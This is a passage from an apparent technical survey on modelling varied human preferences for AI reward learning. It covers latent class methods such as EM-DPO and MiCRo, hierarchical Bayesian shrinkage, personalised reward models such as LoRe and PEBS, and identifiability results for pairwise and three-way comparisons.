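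Chidambaram and colleagues brought EM with probabilistic assignment to direct preference optimisation. Their method, EM-DPO, trains a language model for each class, and each person's choices influence every class's model in proportion to the probabilities from step 2. They tested it on 1,500 simulated users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, whose answers followed real national polls. Each user answered 32 questions. For each country, the table gives the accuracy of the best of the class models, of one pooled model, and of a model trained on that country's data with the labels known:

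| | EM-DPO | Pooled DPO | Known countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (15% of users) | 71.0% | 68.1% | 70.3% |
| Indonesia (20%) | 71.5% | 73.2% | 74.0% |
| Mexico (30%) | 74.7% | 75.4% | 73.8% |
| Pakistan (35%) | 76.7% | 75.4% | 77.9% |

EM-DPO did better for Britain, the smallest group, and slightly worse for Indonesia and Mexico. It widened the reward gap between preferred and rejected answers in all four countries. Chidambaram and colleagues treat this as evidence of better specialisation, though a wider gap can also come from greater confidence. Even knowing the countries improved accuracy only a little over pooling, so there may not be much for a class model to find in this dataset.

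Later methods often assign classes to individual judgements instead of to people. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lets the class shares depend on the prompt, so a medical question and a request for a poem can use different reward models. It also adds a penalty that pulls the shares towards equality, to stop one class from dominating. The penalty may keep a small class from disappearing during training, but the fitted shares no longer estimate the sizes of real groups.

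A second stage of MiCRo adjusts the shares to a user's stated context, using a modest number of extra comparisons. The update multiplies each class's share by the probability that the class assigns to the observed choice, raised to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to one. With τ = 1 this is Bayes' rule again, and one choice of A would move the minority's share from 30% to 60%. With a smaller τ, each choice changes the shares more.

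Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, tested how well these methods recover known classes. They used rankings of four answers by helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness, and hid which criterion had produced each ranking. MaxMin-RLHF, EM-DPO and MiCRo identified the criterion only about 27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. MoPLEx, which models whole rankings and adds computer-generated answers at the bottom of each, was right 71% of the time. The gap is partly because a few pairwise choices provide little information about a mixture. The test also treats each ranking separately, so it is weak evidence of how MaxMin-RLHF or EM-DPO would perform with many linked choices from each person, the data they were designed for. Li and colleagues warn that their clusters might pick up spurious links between preferences and demographic groups.

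Once the classes are known, the system must still work out which one a new user belongs to, and this is harder for small classes. If the minority is 30% of the population, the probability that a user belongs to it rises to 60%, 84% and 95% after they choose A once, twice and three times. If the minority is 3%, the probabilities are only 10%, 28% and 58%. The system could ask the user a question, but *When to Ask a Question* (2026) shows that a system trying to serve the average user well will not ask when one group is small enough, because the expected benefit is too low. Members of the small group then rarely get what they want, even when their answers would contain little noise. Letting users choose a style would avoid this problem.

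### Two classes, three and five

Adding classes can make estimates worse. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad and colleagues ran the hard-assignment algorithm from MaxMin-RLHF on choices generated from their 200 simulated personas, with five comparisons per user. They averaged the weights of the classes and compared the result with the population's true average. Two classes came closer than the pooled fit, but three and five did worse than two. The sign estimator, which ignores who made each choice, came closest.

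They offer two possible explanations. Dividing users among more classes leaves less data for each, so the estimates become noisier. With five classes, the average class has only a fifth of the choices to estimate 2,880 weights. The algorithm may also have stopped at poor local solutions, which are a greater risk with more classes.

Hard assignment probably made both problems worse, because the personas disagreed so little. If one class chose a given kind of answer 55% of the time and another 45%, five choices would put a person in the right class only 59% of the time, and each class would contain many people who belonged in the other.

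It is also unclear how the paper combines the classes, because its text counts each class in proportion to its size while its pseudocode takes a plain average. In the draft example, a plain average gives weights of (2.5, 1.5) instead of the correct (1.9, 1.7), an error that could grow with more classes of unequal size. Either way, the experiment measured only the population average, and a model that estimates this average less well might still serve some groups better. The experiment also used 200 different personas, so there was no true small number of classes to find.

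### Classes or a continuous spread?

Classes suit a population with a few well-separated sets of weights, as in the draft example. There, a two-class model correctly gives A the higher average utility, while a normal distribution fitted to two choices per person puts B first. Classes can also capture correlations between weights without extra parameters. With ten attributes, two classes need 21 parameters, compared with 65 for a normal distribution with every correlation. A developer who can maintain only three versions of a system may also want three classes even if people vary continuously, because the task is then to choose three useful compromises.

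A continuous distribution is the better choice when people differ by degrees. A class model must divide them at arbitrary points, and the number of classes tends to grow with more data. It also gives everyone in a class the same weights, so it can hide disagreement within a large class, just as a pooled model hides it in the whole population.

A combined model gives each class its own average weights and its own spread around them:

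$$f(w) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} s_c\, N(w;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$$

N is a normal distribution, μ_c is the class's average weights, and Σ_c describes how weights vary and correlate within the class. Suppose the majority's utility differences between A and B had an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, instead of all being −1. Then 16% of the majority would value A more. A plain two-class model would have to move these people to the minority or treat their choices as noise, while the combined model can keep them in the majority with weights that differ from its average.

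The combined model needs much more data. With ten attributes, two classes with full correlations need 131 parameters. Three choices between A and B would not be enough even for the simple example, because a two-class model with no spread within classes already fits every pattern of answers exactly. The combined model makes most sense when people have answered many varied questions and a plain class model keeps splitting large groups into classes that differ only slightly.

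## Hierarchical Bayesian models: estimating one person's weights

Mixed logit and latent class models describe a population, but a system commenting on a draft needs to satisfy one particular writer. *Individual-Level Parameters* (Train, 2012) illustrates this problem using a mixed logit model of how anglers choose where to fish. The weight on having a campground at the site has a mean of 0.116 and a standard deviation of 1.655, which implies that 47% of anglers dislike campgrounds and 53% like them. To work out which group a particular angler belongs to, we have to combine this distribution with that angler's own choices.

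### The levels of the model

A hierarchical Bayesian model has three levels, with priors on top:

- **Answers.** Person i chooses between options with the usual logit probabilities, given that person's weights w_i.
- **Personal weights.** Each w_i is a draw from a population distribution, typically a normal with mean μ and covariance Σ.
- **Population distribution.** The values of μ and Σ are unknown too, so the analyst gives them *priors*, distributions that express which values are plausible before any data arrive.

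Bayes' rule combines these levels into a *posterior distribution* over all the unknowns at once:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_N,\mu,\Sigma \mid \text{answers}) \;\propto\; p(\mu,\Sigma)\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Big[N(w_i;\mu,\Sigma)\prod_{t}\sigma(w_i\cdot x_{it})\Big]$$

There is no simple formula for this distribution, so software draws samples from it. A common method, *Gibbs sampling*, updates one group of unknowns at a time:

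1. Keep μ and Σ fixed, and draw new weights for each person that suit both the person's answers and the population distribution.
2. Keep everybody's weights and Σ fixed, and draw a new μ near the average of the current weights.
3. Keep the weights and μ fixed, and draw a new Σ near their current spread and correlations.
4. Repeat thousands of times, discard the early rounds and keep the rest.

With logit probabilities, step 1 needs a workaround. The software proposes a small change to a person's weights, always accepts it if the new weights fit better, and sometimes accepts it if they fit worse. Suppose someone has chosen answer A over B twice, and the population's utility differences between A and B currently have a mean of −0.17 and a standard deviation of 2.0. Changing this person's difference from −1 to +1 makes the two choices 7.4 times as probable. The new value is slightly rarer in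 the population, so it fits 6.8 times as well once both are counted, and the software accepts it. It would accept the reverse change only 15% of the time (1 ÷ 6.8). Over many rounds, each value therefore turns up in proportion to how well it fits.

The average of a person's draws is an estimate of their weights, and the spread of the draws shows how uncertain that estimate is.

### Fitting the population first

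Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, reach similar estimates in two stages. They fit the population distribution by maximum simulated likelihood, as for any mixed logit, and then apply Bayes' rule to each person:

$$h(w\mid \text{answers},\theta)=\frac{P(\text{answers}\mid w)\,f(w\mid\theta)}{P(\text{answers}\mid\theta)}$$

In practice, they draw many sets of weights from the fitted population and average them, counting each set in proportion to how probable it makes the person's answers. The earlier mixed logit example had three equally likely utility differences between A and B, namely −1, 0 and 3. These make two choices of A 7.2%, 25.0% and 90.7% probable. For someone who chose A twice, the average difference is therefore

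$$\frac{-1\times 0.072+0\times 0.250+3\times 0.907}{0.072+0.250+0.907}=2.15$$

compared with 0.67 for someone who has not answered yet. The chance that this person chooses A a third time is 82%, up from 57% for a stranger.

The simplest two-stage calculation differs from Gibbs sampling mainly by treating the fitted population means and spreads as exact, while Gibbs sampling carries the uncertainty about them into every personal estimate. Revelt and Train's method can also include that uncertainty by repeating the calculation for many plausible values of the means and spreads. With thousands of people, the uncertainty should matter little.

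### How many answers does one person need?

Revelt and Train tested their method on simulated customers whose true weights they knew. Two of the four weights were the same for everyone, and the other two varied between customers, each with a mean and standard deviation of 1. Each question offered three options.

| Answers per person | Average error in a personal weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.72 |
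| 10 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.25 |

The first ten answers remove nearly half of the error, more than the next forty do. Conditions were favourable because the calculation used the true population distribution and only two weights varied. Weights would be harder to estimate for PRISM participants, who made a median of 19 comparisons and whose choices involve far more than two attributes.

Revelt and Train then studied 361 electricity customers. Each answered 8 to 12 questions, choosing among four suppliers that differed in price, contract length and familiarity. The average customer disliked long contracts, with a weight of −0.21 per year, but one customer's estimate was +0.20. A supplier could offer that person a long contract at a higher price, but could not learn this from a pooled model.

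To test the estimates, Revelt and Train held back each customer's last choice. The model gave the chosen option an average probability of 0.35 without the customer's earlier answers and 0.50 with them. The prediction improved for 260 customers, by 0.25 on average, and got worse for the other 101, by 0.11. Some of those losses are bad luck. Others may have arisen because the last question involved a new trade-off, or because the model left out attributes that matter to a few people but not to the average customer. Modellers commonly drop attributes whose average effect is insignificant, which can remove the ones that make a person's preferences unusual.

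### Shrinkage

When a person has given few answers, the population distribution has a large influence on the estimate. Suppose the population's candour weights follow a normal distribution with mean m = 1 and standard deviation τ = 1, and one person's own answers suggest a weight of 4, with standard error s. If the error is also normal, the best estimate is

$$\hat w = m+\omega\,(4-m), \qquad \omega=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

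With a standard error of 1.5, ω is 1/3.25 = 0.31 and the estimate is 1.92. With a standard error of 0.5, ω is 0.8 and the estimate is 3.4. This pull towards the population average is called *shrinkage*, and it weakens as a person's own answers become more informative.

Shrinkage reduces average error because an extreme result from noisy data is usually partly luck. A weight of 4 is three standard deviations above the mean, so people with a true weight of 4 are much rarer than people with a true weight of 2 whose answers happened to overstate it. Among everyone whose answers suggest 4 with a standard error of 1.5, the average true weight is 1.92. Across the whole population, shrinkage cuts the typical (root-mean-square) error from 1.5 to 0.83.

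But someone whose weight really is 4 does badly. With a standard error of 1.5, their estimate averages 1.92 however the noise falls, and their typical error rises from 1.5 to 2.13. In general, shrinkage helps a person whose distance d from the population mean satisfies

$$d^2 < 2\tau^2+s^2$$

Here, using other people's data improves the estimate for anyone whose weight is within 2.06 of the mean, which is 96% of the population. For the other 4%, an estimate from their own data alone would be more accurate.

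The smaller a minority is, the further its members' estimated weights are pulled toward the majority's. In the draft example, the majority gives candour a weight of 1 and the minority a weight of 4. Suppose the analyst assumes a normal distribution with the correct mean and spread, and each person's answers have a standard error of 1.5. If the minority is 30% of the population, its members' estimated candour weights average 2.9. If it is 3%, the population's weights are much less spread out and the minority's estimates average 1.4. With reassurance estimated the same way, the typical estimates for candour and reassurance are (2.9, 1.6) for a member of the larger minority and (1.4, 2.0) for a member of the smaller one. The system would send the frank answer A to the first person and the warm answer B to the second, although both have weights of (4, 1) and gave equally informative answers.

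*Group-level means* let the model shrink each person's estimate towards the average for their group. In the earlier figures, half of the experienced writers belong to the 30% minority, compared with 10% of everyone else. If each group has its own mean and spread, an experienced writer with a true weight of 4 gets an average estimate of 3.25, up from 2.9. An inexperienced writer with the same true weight gets 2.0, down from 2.9. Group means therefore make estimates for people with unusual weights more accurate in the group where those weights are more common, but less accurate in the other group.

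*Heavier-tailed priors* give extreme weights more probability. If we replace the normal distribution with a Student t distribution that has three degrees of freedom and the same mean and standard deviation, the estimate with a standard error of 0.5 rises from 3.4 to about 3.7, but the estimate with a standard error of 1.5 falls from 1.92 to about 1.7. The second estimate falls because the t distribution also puts more people close to the mean, which makes noise a more likely explanation for an unusual result. A heavier-tailed prior therefore pulls unusual people's estimates less toward the mean only after they have answered enough questions.

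The third option is to report the full uncertainty. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, sample a posterior distribution over one person's weights on 16 to 29 predefined dimensions, then use its average to blend models that each specialise in one dimension. Their prior is fixed in advance rather than learned from other people, so the method is Bayesian but not hierarchical. In simulations, their 90% intervals contained the true weight 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. When the intervals are wide, a system can ask another question or offer two versions of a reply.

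That coverage is an average over people drawn from the prior, and it can be far lower for people with unusual weights. In the shrinkage example with a standard error of 1.5, the 90% interval runs from 0.6 to 3.3. For people whose true weight is 4, intervals computed this way contain that weight only about 6% of the time.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. By October 2017 it had collected over 30 million answers from more than 180 countries. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to some of these answers, an early use of the method for moral choices.

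Each scenario has two outcomes that save different characters, such as a female doctor or an elderly man. The model converts 24 features of the characters and their circumstances into 18 abstract features. Saving a female doctor, for example, counts towards both "female" and "doctor". Kim and colleagues call a person's weights on these abstract features *moral principles*. Choices then follow the usual logit formula.

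People's weights vary around the mean of their group, which can be a country, a culture or a region. Each group also has its own covariance matrix, so an answer about one principle can inform the estimate of another. If people who value infants highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, seeing someone save an infant raises the estimates of both weights for that person. This sharing is essential because a session yields only 13 yes-or-no answers, too few to determine 18 separate weights. Kim and colleagues fitted the model to 99 people from Denmark and found clear differences between individual Danes and the Danish average.

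For a test of prediction, they drew samples of 4 to 128 people from a pool of 10,000, trained on each person's first eight judgments and predicted the other five. They compared the model with three simpler ones:

- one set of weights for everybody, on the original characters
- one set of weights for everybody, on the abstract principles
- separate weights for each person, with no sharing between people

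The separate weights did not become more accurate as the sample grew, because other people's answers had no effect on them. The hierarchical model kept improving, and Kim and colleagues report gains from the abstract principles, the personal weights and the sharing of information between people. But they treated everyone in a sample as one group, so the test doesn't show whether country-level means improve prediction.

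### Personal weights in reward models

Recent methods for language models also divide the work between something everyone shares and something personal, but they differ in what a person can change:

| | Shared | Personal | Answers from a new person |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | a few learned reward components | a weight on each component | about 4 to 50 comparisons in its tests |
| PEBS | one reward model | a slope and an offset | at least 5 ratings |
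| In-context reward adaptation | one transformer | the examples in its input | 4 to 16 choices in its test on people |

LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, comes from Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*. It learns several reward functions from everyone's comparisons, and a person's reward is a weighted average of them:

$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{k} w_{ik}R_k(x,y), \qquad w_{ik}\ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_{ik}=1$$

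Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and R_k is a shared component. For a new user, the system keeps the components fixed and fits only the weights. On PRISM, with about four comparisons per person, Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for a pooled model.

Later tests have not supported that gain. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found that LoRe's released code formatted chosen answers as plain text and rejected answers as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen answer from the punctuation. Fixing this reduced accuracy in their run from about 98% to about 59%, roughly the level of the original reward model without personal weights. According to Eldagla and colleagues, LoRe's developers confirmed in correspondence that the bug affected the published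 figures. In a separate comparison using a smaller language model, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, measured 60.0% for LoRe on PRISM and 60.1% for a pooled model.

LoRe also lacks the top level of a hierarchical model. It fits a new person's weights to that person's comparisons alone, without pulling them towards typical weights. Lee and colleagues instead represent each person by a distribution, with a prior learned from everybody. Their method reached 61.8% on PRISM, a gain of 1.7 points over pooling. Its main benefit may be better calibration, since it cut calibration error (the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

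Eldagla and colleagues directly tested how much the personal part of the model contributes to accuracy. They wrote each person's weights as a population term plus a personal deviation, the same split that *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses to learn individual tastes in images. They penalized large deviations, which has the same effect as a normal prior. They fitted the model to comparisons from 200 people in Community Alignment (a median of 225 each), then set every deviation to zero. Accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For new users, adding personal deviations was never more accurate than using the population term alone, and with only five comparisons it reduced accuracy by 1.2 points. They found no reliable benefit in PRISM either.

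The method can find strong personal differences. With simulated people who had opposing tastes, it predicted 91% of choices using each person's own weights and 52% using one set for everybody. It also recovered an artificial preference added to the PRISM data. So having too few answers doesn't fully explain the failure on real comparisons. Real people may disagree less on these pairs than the simulated people did, or they may disagree about things that the underlying reward model doesn't measure. That model learned one common standard of quality and might have discarded some of the information on which people differ.

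Other personalised reward models may have particular trouble with minorities. *PAFO* (2026) argues that a personalised model trained on everyone's data tends to learn the majority's preferences, because the majority supplies most of the data. It proposes training the model further on the minority's comparisons, which requires knowing who belongs to the minority.

### Adjusting ratings without changing rankings

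*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies the shrinkage formula almost unchanged, but to ratings instead of choices. A shared reward model scores each answer, and a personal slope and offset convert that score into the person's predicted rating from 0 to 100. PEBS estimates the slope and offset from the person's ratings, then shrinks each towards the population average. It estimates the population variance τ² by taking the variance of the individual estimates and subtracting the part due to sampling error. Like Revelt and Train's method, this approach, called *empirical Bayes*, fits the population first.

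Pooling 1,394 PRISM participants under one slope and offset gave a typical error of 25.5 rating points. Fitting each person separately reduced it to 23.7, and shrinkage reduced it to 23.3, an improvement of 8.6% over pooling. Most of that improvement came from the offset, which reflects whether someone tends to give high or low ratings. Shrinkage was more accurate than pooling once a person had given five ratings, but less accurate at around three. Separate fits needed 20 ratings per person to match pooling.

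PEBS cannot change which answer a person is predicted to rank first, because a positive slope keeps the shared scores in the same order. It predicted 68.3% of pairwise choices correctly with or without the personal adjustment. In the draft example, it could learn that minority members give B low marks, but not that they prefer A. Raj reports that the method helped 71.9% of raters and hurt 28.1%, almost the same split as among the electricity customers. He recommends checking how it affects minorities when unusual views matter.

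The normal distribution can also be a poor assumption. Raj's formula for forecasting the gain from a small pilot was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four sets of numerical ratings. On MultiPref, which records preferences in ordered categories, it forecast a gain of 18.0%, but the actual gain was 0.5%. Raj suggests that such data need a different distribution, possibly a Student t.

### Learning a person from examples in the prompt

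In-context reward adaptation predicts a person's choices without storing weights for that person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) trains one transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) on many people's choices. To predict a new person's choice, the system includes some of that person's earlier choices in the input, without changing the network's parameters.

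Sun and colleagues prove that a simple version of this method stays biased however many examples it has. It summarises a person by averaging the attribute differences between the options in their examples, reversing the sign when they chose the second option. It then converts this summary into weights using one linear conversion learned from other people. Suppose the two options in every example differ by one unit of candour. With many examples, the summary approaches 0.46 for a person with a candour weight of 1 and 0.96 for a person with a weight of 4. A conversion that is right for the first person would give the second a weight of 2.1 instead of 4.

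The paper describes adaptation from choices alone as fundamentally impossible, but its proof covers only a transformer with a single linear attention layer. Given enough varied choices, an ordinary logit fit can distinguish a weight of 1 from a weight of 4. The bias comes from the linear conversion, and a more flexible network might avoid it.

Their remedy is to include how long each choice took. In a standard model of decision-making, people decide faster when their preference is stronger, and dividing the average choice (each coded as +1 or −1) by the average time gives a quantity proportional to the difference in utility between the two options. The theory requires averaging over several people with identical weights, which would be hard to arrange.

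They tested a small language model, GPT-2, on 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. The table shows its accuracy for people unlike those in its training data:

| Examples from the person | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Response times helped more as the number of examples grew. The paper gives no pooled baseline for these people, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from learning about the individual. The method would also be harder to apply to chatbot answers, because people take longer to read long replies regardless of which reply they prefer.

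### Components without names

The components that LoRe learns may not match concepts that people recognise. In the draft example, we could replace candour and reassurance with their sum and their difference (candour minus reassurance). The majority's weights would change from (1, 2) to (1.5, −0.5), and the minority's from (4, 1) to (2.5, 1.5). Every answer would keep the same utility for everyone, so data on people's choices couldn't distinguish the two descriptions. LoRe rules out this replacement because it doesn't allow negative weights, but the components it does allow still don't come with names.

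*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses personal reward models of this kind as voters. Freedman cites work suggesting that ten comparisons can be enough to fit a new person's weights, but acknowledges that the components are not inherently interpretable. Eldagla and colleagues tried to interpret the population's overall preference by comparing it with eleven named concepts. It matched seven better than chance, but only weakly. The matches also depended on which language model wrote the examples that defined each concept. For "repetition", two language models given the same instructions produced definitions with a cosine similarity of −0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

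A user therefore could not tell whether a weight of 0.4 on a learned component is right. With predefined attributes, as in the Moral Machine model, a user could at least object that the system underestimates how much they care about candour.

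## What the choices can and cannot reveal

Replacing candour and reassurance with their sum and difference left every choice unchanged, so choices alone could never show which description was right. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would settle its value. Even with a fixed list of attributes, the answer depends on which of four quantities we want:

- **The average weights**, which determine the answer with the highest average utility.
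- **Their spread**, meaning how far weights vary and correlate. Some ways of combining people's weights need this as well as the average.
- **The whole distribution**, which shows, for example, how many people prefer A to B.
- **One person's weights**, which a system needs in order to personalise.

The mean and standard deviation do not determine the whole distribution. In the draft example, the utility difference between A and B has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.83. If it followed a bell curve, 54% of people would value A more, but the true figure is 30%.

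### One answer per person, or two

If each person answers only once, we cannot distinguish the example's two opposed groups from a uniform population in which everyone is nearly indifferent, with a utility difference of −0.10. This is because 47.4% of people choose A in both cases.

A second answer separates them, since 32.3% of the divided population choose A both times and only 22.5% of the uniform one. If p is a person's chance of choosing A, the share choosing A twice is the average of p², and

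$$\operatorname{Var}(p)=\mathbb{E}[p^2]-\mathbb{E}[p]^2=0.323-0.225=0.098$$

In the uniform population this variance is zero. The calculation assumes that the noise is independent each time a person chooses. If people remember their first choice and repeat it to seem consistent, even a uniform population will look divided, so it is safer to ask each person about two different pairs of answers.

Two answers from each person about a single pair give the variance of p but not the shape of its distribution. The mixed logit's bell curve could therefore match the 32.3% and still describe the wrong population. To learn the shape, researchers need either more answers per person or more varied questions.

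### Questions in every direction

In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) analyse how much varied questions can achieve under three strong assumptions. Utility is a weighted sum of known attributes. Everyone's weight vector has the same length, set to 1. The researcher can find two answers whose attributes differ in any chosen proportions. Their main analysis also assumes that people choose without noise.

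Think of a question as an arrow q that lists the attribute differences between the two answers. For A against B it points along (1, −1). Suppose we put questions to one person in every direction, keep the arrow whenever they choose the first option, and count zero otherwise. When we average the results, everything to the left and right of the person's weights w cancels by symmetry. What remains is an arrow that points exactly along w. Its length is the same for everybody (with two attributes, 1/π or about 0.32), so averaging over people gives 0.32 times the average weights. The order of averaging makes no difference, so we can ask each person a single question in a random direction:

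$$\mathbb{E}[w]=\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[Q(q)\,q\big]$$

Here Q(q) is the share of people who choose the first option, and c is the common length.

One answer per person does not reveal how much people's weights vary. Suppose half the population likes candour and dislikes reassurance, with weights proportional to (1, −1), while the other half has the opposite tastes. Choices will split evenly on every question. They will also split evenly if half the people like both attributes and half dislike both. Adding equal amounts of candour and reassurance to a reply would make no difference to anyone in the first population but would divide the second, yet we cannot tell from one answer per person which population we have.

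With two answers from the same person, we can multiply the two arrows. The average product is proportional to the products of that person's weights with one another. Opposite tastes no longer cancel, because (−1) × (−1) = 1. Averaging over people gives the spread and correlations of the weights.

By the same logic, three answers per person would give the average of every product of three weights, and so on. But Ge and colleagues prove that two answers are already enough for the whole distribution. With two attributes, we can describe a person's weights by an angle φ, writing them as (cos φ, sin φ). Swapping the two options in a question simply reverses the answer. Single answers therefore reveal the population averages of cos φ, cos 3φ, cos 5φ and the matching sines, but nothing about even multiples such as cos 2φ. Linked answers fill the gaps, because products of odd terms produce even ones:

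$$\cos\varphi\cos 3\varphi=\tfrac12(\cos 2\varphi+\cos 4\varphi)$$

Only one distribution fits all of these averages. With more attributes, spherical harmonics replace sines and cosines. The theorem also holds when people choose with Bradley-Terry noise.

A *graded* comparison, which asks whether someone strongly prefers the first option, can do the same with one answer per person. A strong preference means that the utility difference exceeds some threshold. Suppose people in the draft example answer without noise and the threshold is 2. Then 30% of the divided population strongly prefers A, while nobody in the uniform population strongly prefers either answer. Opposed camps don't cancel out, because someone who doesn't strongly prefer A need not strongly prefer B. The proof works for almost every threshold between 0 and 1, but the researcher must control how far apart the two answers are,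 and everyone must use the same threshold. If some people call every preference strong, a difference in how people use the word will look like a difference in weights. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to ask about intensity properly.

### Why average utility can still be out of reach

The survey by Halpern and colleagues explains that, for any fixed pair of answers, the shares of choices do not determine average utility unless the chance of choosing an answer rises linearly with the utility difference. For example, the divided and uniform populations produce the same share but have average utility differences of +0.2 and −0.10. A theorem that recovers average weights from one comparison per person seems to contradict this result.

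Ge and colleagues partly avoid this by assuming that everyone's weights have the same length. The majority's weights (1, 2) have a length of 2.24, and the minority's (4, 1) a length of 4.12. Rescaled to length 1, they become (0.45, 0.89) and (0.97, 0.24), with an average of (0.60, 0.70). That average favours B, whereas the average of the original weights, (1.9, 1.7), favours A. If people choose without noise, the length of their weights doesn't affect their choices, so no question could reveal it. The theorem therefore recovers an average in which everyone's weights count equally, which can favour a different option from an average that gives strong feelings more influence.

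Being free to choose the questions also helps, and when people choose with logit noise it helps even if the lengths differ. The logistic curve is almost straight for tiny utility differences, so choices between very similar answers show which side the average favours, although choices between A and B do not. If two answers differ a tenth as much as A and B, the majority chooses the franker one 47.5% of the time and the minority 57.4%, which averages 50.5% across the population, compared with 49.7% in the uniform population.

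This method would need about 42,000 respondents before the gap between 50.5% and 50% reached two standard errors. It would also fail if readers ignored small differences in candour, because it relies on the logit formula being right for answers they can barely tell apart.

### One choice among three

Chidambaram and colleagues seem to disagree with Ge and colleagues, arguing that comparisons of two answers are fundamentally insufficient for learning how preferences vary and that developers should ask people to pick their favourite of three. Their proof uses the same pair of opposed camps, with logit noise. It covers only one comparison per person, so it doesn't rule out learning the distribution of preferences from two comparisons by the same person.

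A choice among three options carries information that unlinked pairs lack. If people in the draft example choose once among A, B and C, 26.8% choose C, compared with 33.3% in the uniform population. C is the compromise, and it loses votes from both sides because each of the opposed groups likes another option better.

The logit formula shows why the third option makes this difference. When an option's utility varies a little between people, its average share changes by roughly half the variance times

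$$p(1-p)(1-2p)$$

where p is the chance of choosing it. For two equally attractive options p is 1/2 and the expression is zero, so a small spread leaves no trace. For three it is 2/27.

Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem by Fox and colleagues (2012) for the *random-coefficients logit*, another name for the mixed logit. One choice per person settles the entire distribution of weights, including their lengths, under four conditions:

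- Each choice offers at least three options.
- The options' attribute scores can take any values in some region around zero.
- People's weights are independent of the questions they see.
- Extreme weights are rare enough that the averages of high powers of the weights do not grow too fast.

Many common studies and models do not meet these conditions. Three fixed answers such as A, B and C do not cover a region. When participants write their own prompts, as in PRISM, their weights may be related to the answers they see. Normal distributions satisfy the condition on extreme weights, but lognormal distributions, a popular way of keeping weights positive, do not. A lognormal distribution might still be identifiable, but this proof does not establish it.

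Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each person made one choice among phrases such as "act wild and crazy". The table shows how accurately the best model for each personality predicted its choices:

| | Personalities known | EM-DPO, three options | EM-DPO, two options | Pooled DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality 1 (30%) | 76.0% | 58.4% | 51.5% | 53.2% |
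| Its opposite (30%) | 77.3% | 58.4% | 55.0% | 51.2% |
| Personality 3 (40%) | 71.0% | 63.4% | 65.1% | 66.6% |

Offering three options instead of two improved accuracy for the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but accuracy stayed far below the level reached with known labels. Identifiability may not explain the whole gain, because choosing one phrase from three also provides more information than choosing one from two.

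The theorem by Fox and colleagues gets much of its power from the attributes. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) uses no attributes and represents each person as a ranking of the options. It describes two populations choosing among three options, a, b and c. In the first, all six possible rankings are equally common. In the second, half the people rank a first and c last, and the other half rank c first and a last. Both populations split evenly on every pair of options, so the pairwise totals can't distinguish them, even though b is the favourite of a third of the first population and of nobody in the second.

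Three-way choices are enough to calculate how much an option's rank varies between people, but pairs are not. Three-way choices still don't settle the full distribution of rankings. For any set size, two different populations can match on every set of options up to that size and differ on a larger one. Pairs are enough in special cases, such as when the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. These methods need only the share of people choosing each option, so nobody has to store one person's answers together. That may matter to a developer who cannot keep linked records for privacy reasons.

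### If there are only two groups

Single comparisons are much more informative if we assume that the population contains only a few groups. In *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) study exactly two groups, each choosing by its own Bradley-Terry model. They prove that, with at least five options, comparisons between every pair almost always determine both groups' utilities and sizes, even without knowing which answers came from the same person or group. Earlier proofs needed several answers from the same person or group, or a mixture of two-way and three-way choices.

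Four options are too few because they form only six pairs, which give six shares. The model has seven unknowns: three utility differences in each of the two groups, and the size of one group. Five options give ten shares and nine unknowns. Having enough equations does not guarantee a single solution, so Zhang and colleagues use algebraic geometry to show that the number of solutions is the same for almost all values of the unknowns. They then check by computer that one suitable case has a single solution, which means almost all cases do. When people choose among three options at a time, four options are enough.

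"Almost always" means that utilities and group sizes drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of being an exception. Two opposite camps of exactly equal size are one exception, so the theorem is compatible with the failures above. A population close to that case is identifiable in principle, but its shares would all be near 50%, and a realistic survey might not distinguish it from indifference. The theorem also covers only two groups. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, call such mixtures notoriously difficult to analyse.

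Fang and colleagues note that even a model that fits the choices perfectly reveals only differences in utility within each group. The choices therefore do not show which group is better off with a given answer.

The results fit together once we set their assumptions side by side:

| Answers from each person | Main assumptions | What unlimited data settle |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison, same pair for everyone | Logit noise, any utilities | Not even the average utility difference |
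| One comparison, varied pairs | Weighted sum, equal lengths, questions in every direction | The average weights but not the spread |
| Two linked comparisons, varied pairs | Weighted sum, equal lengths, questions in every direction | The whole distribution |
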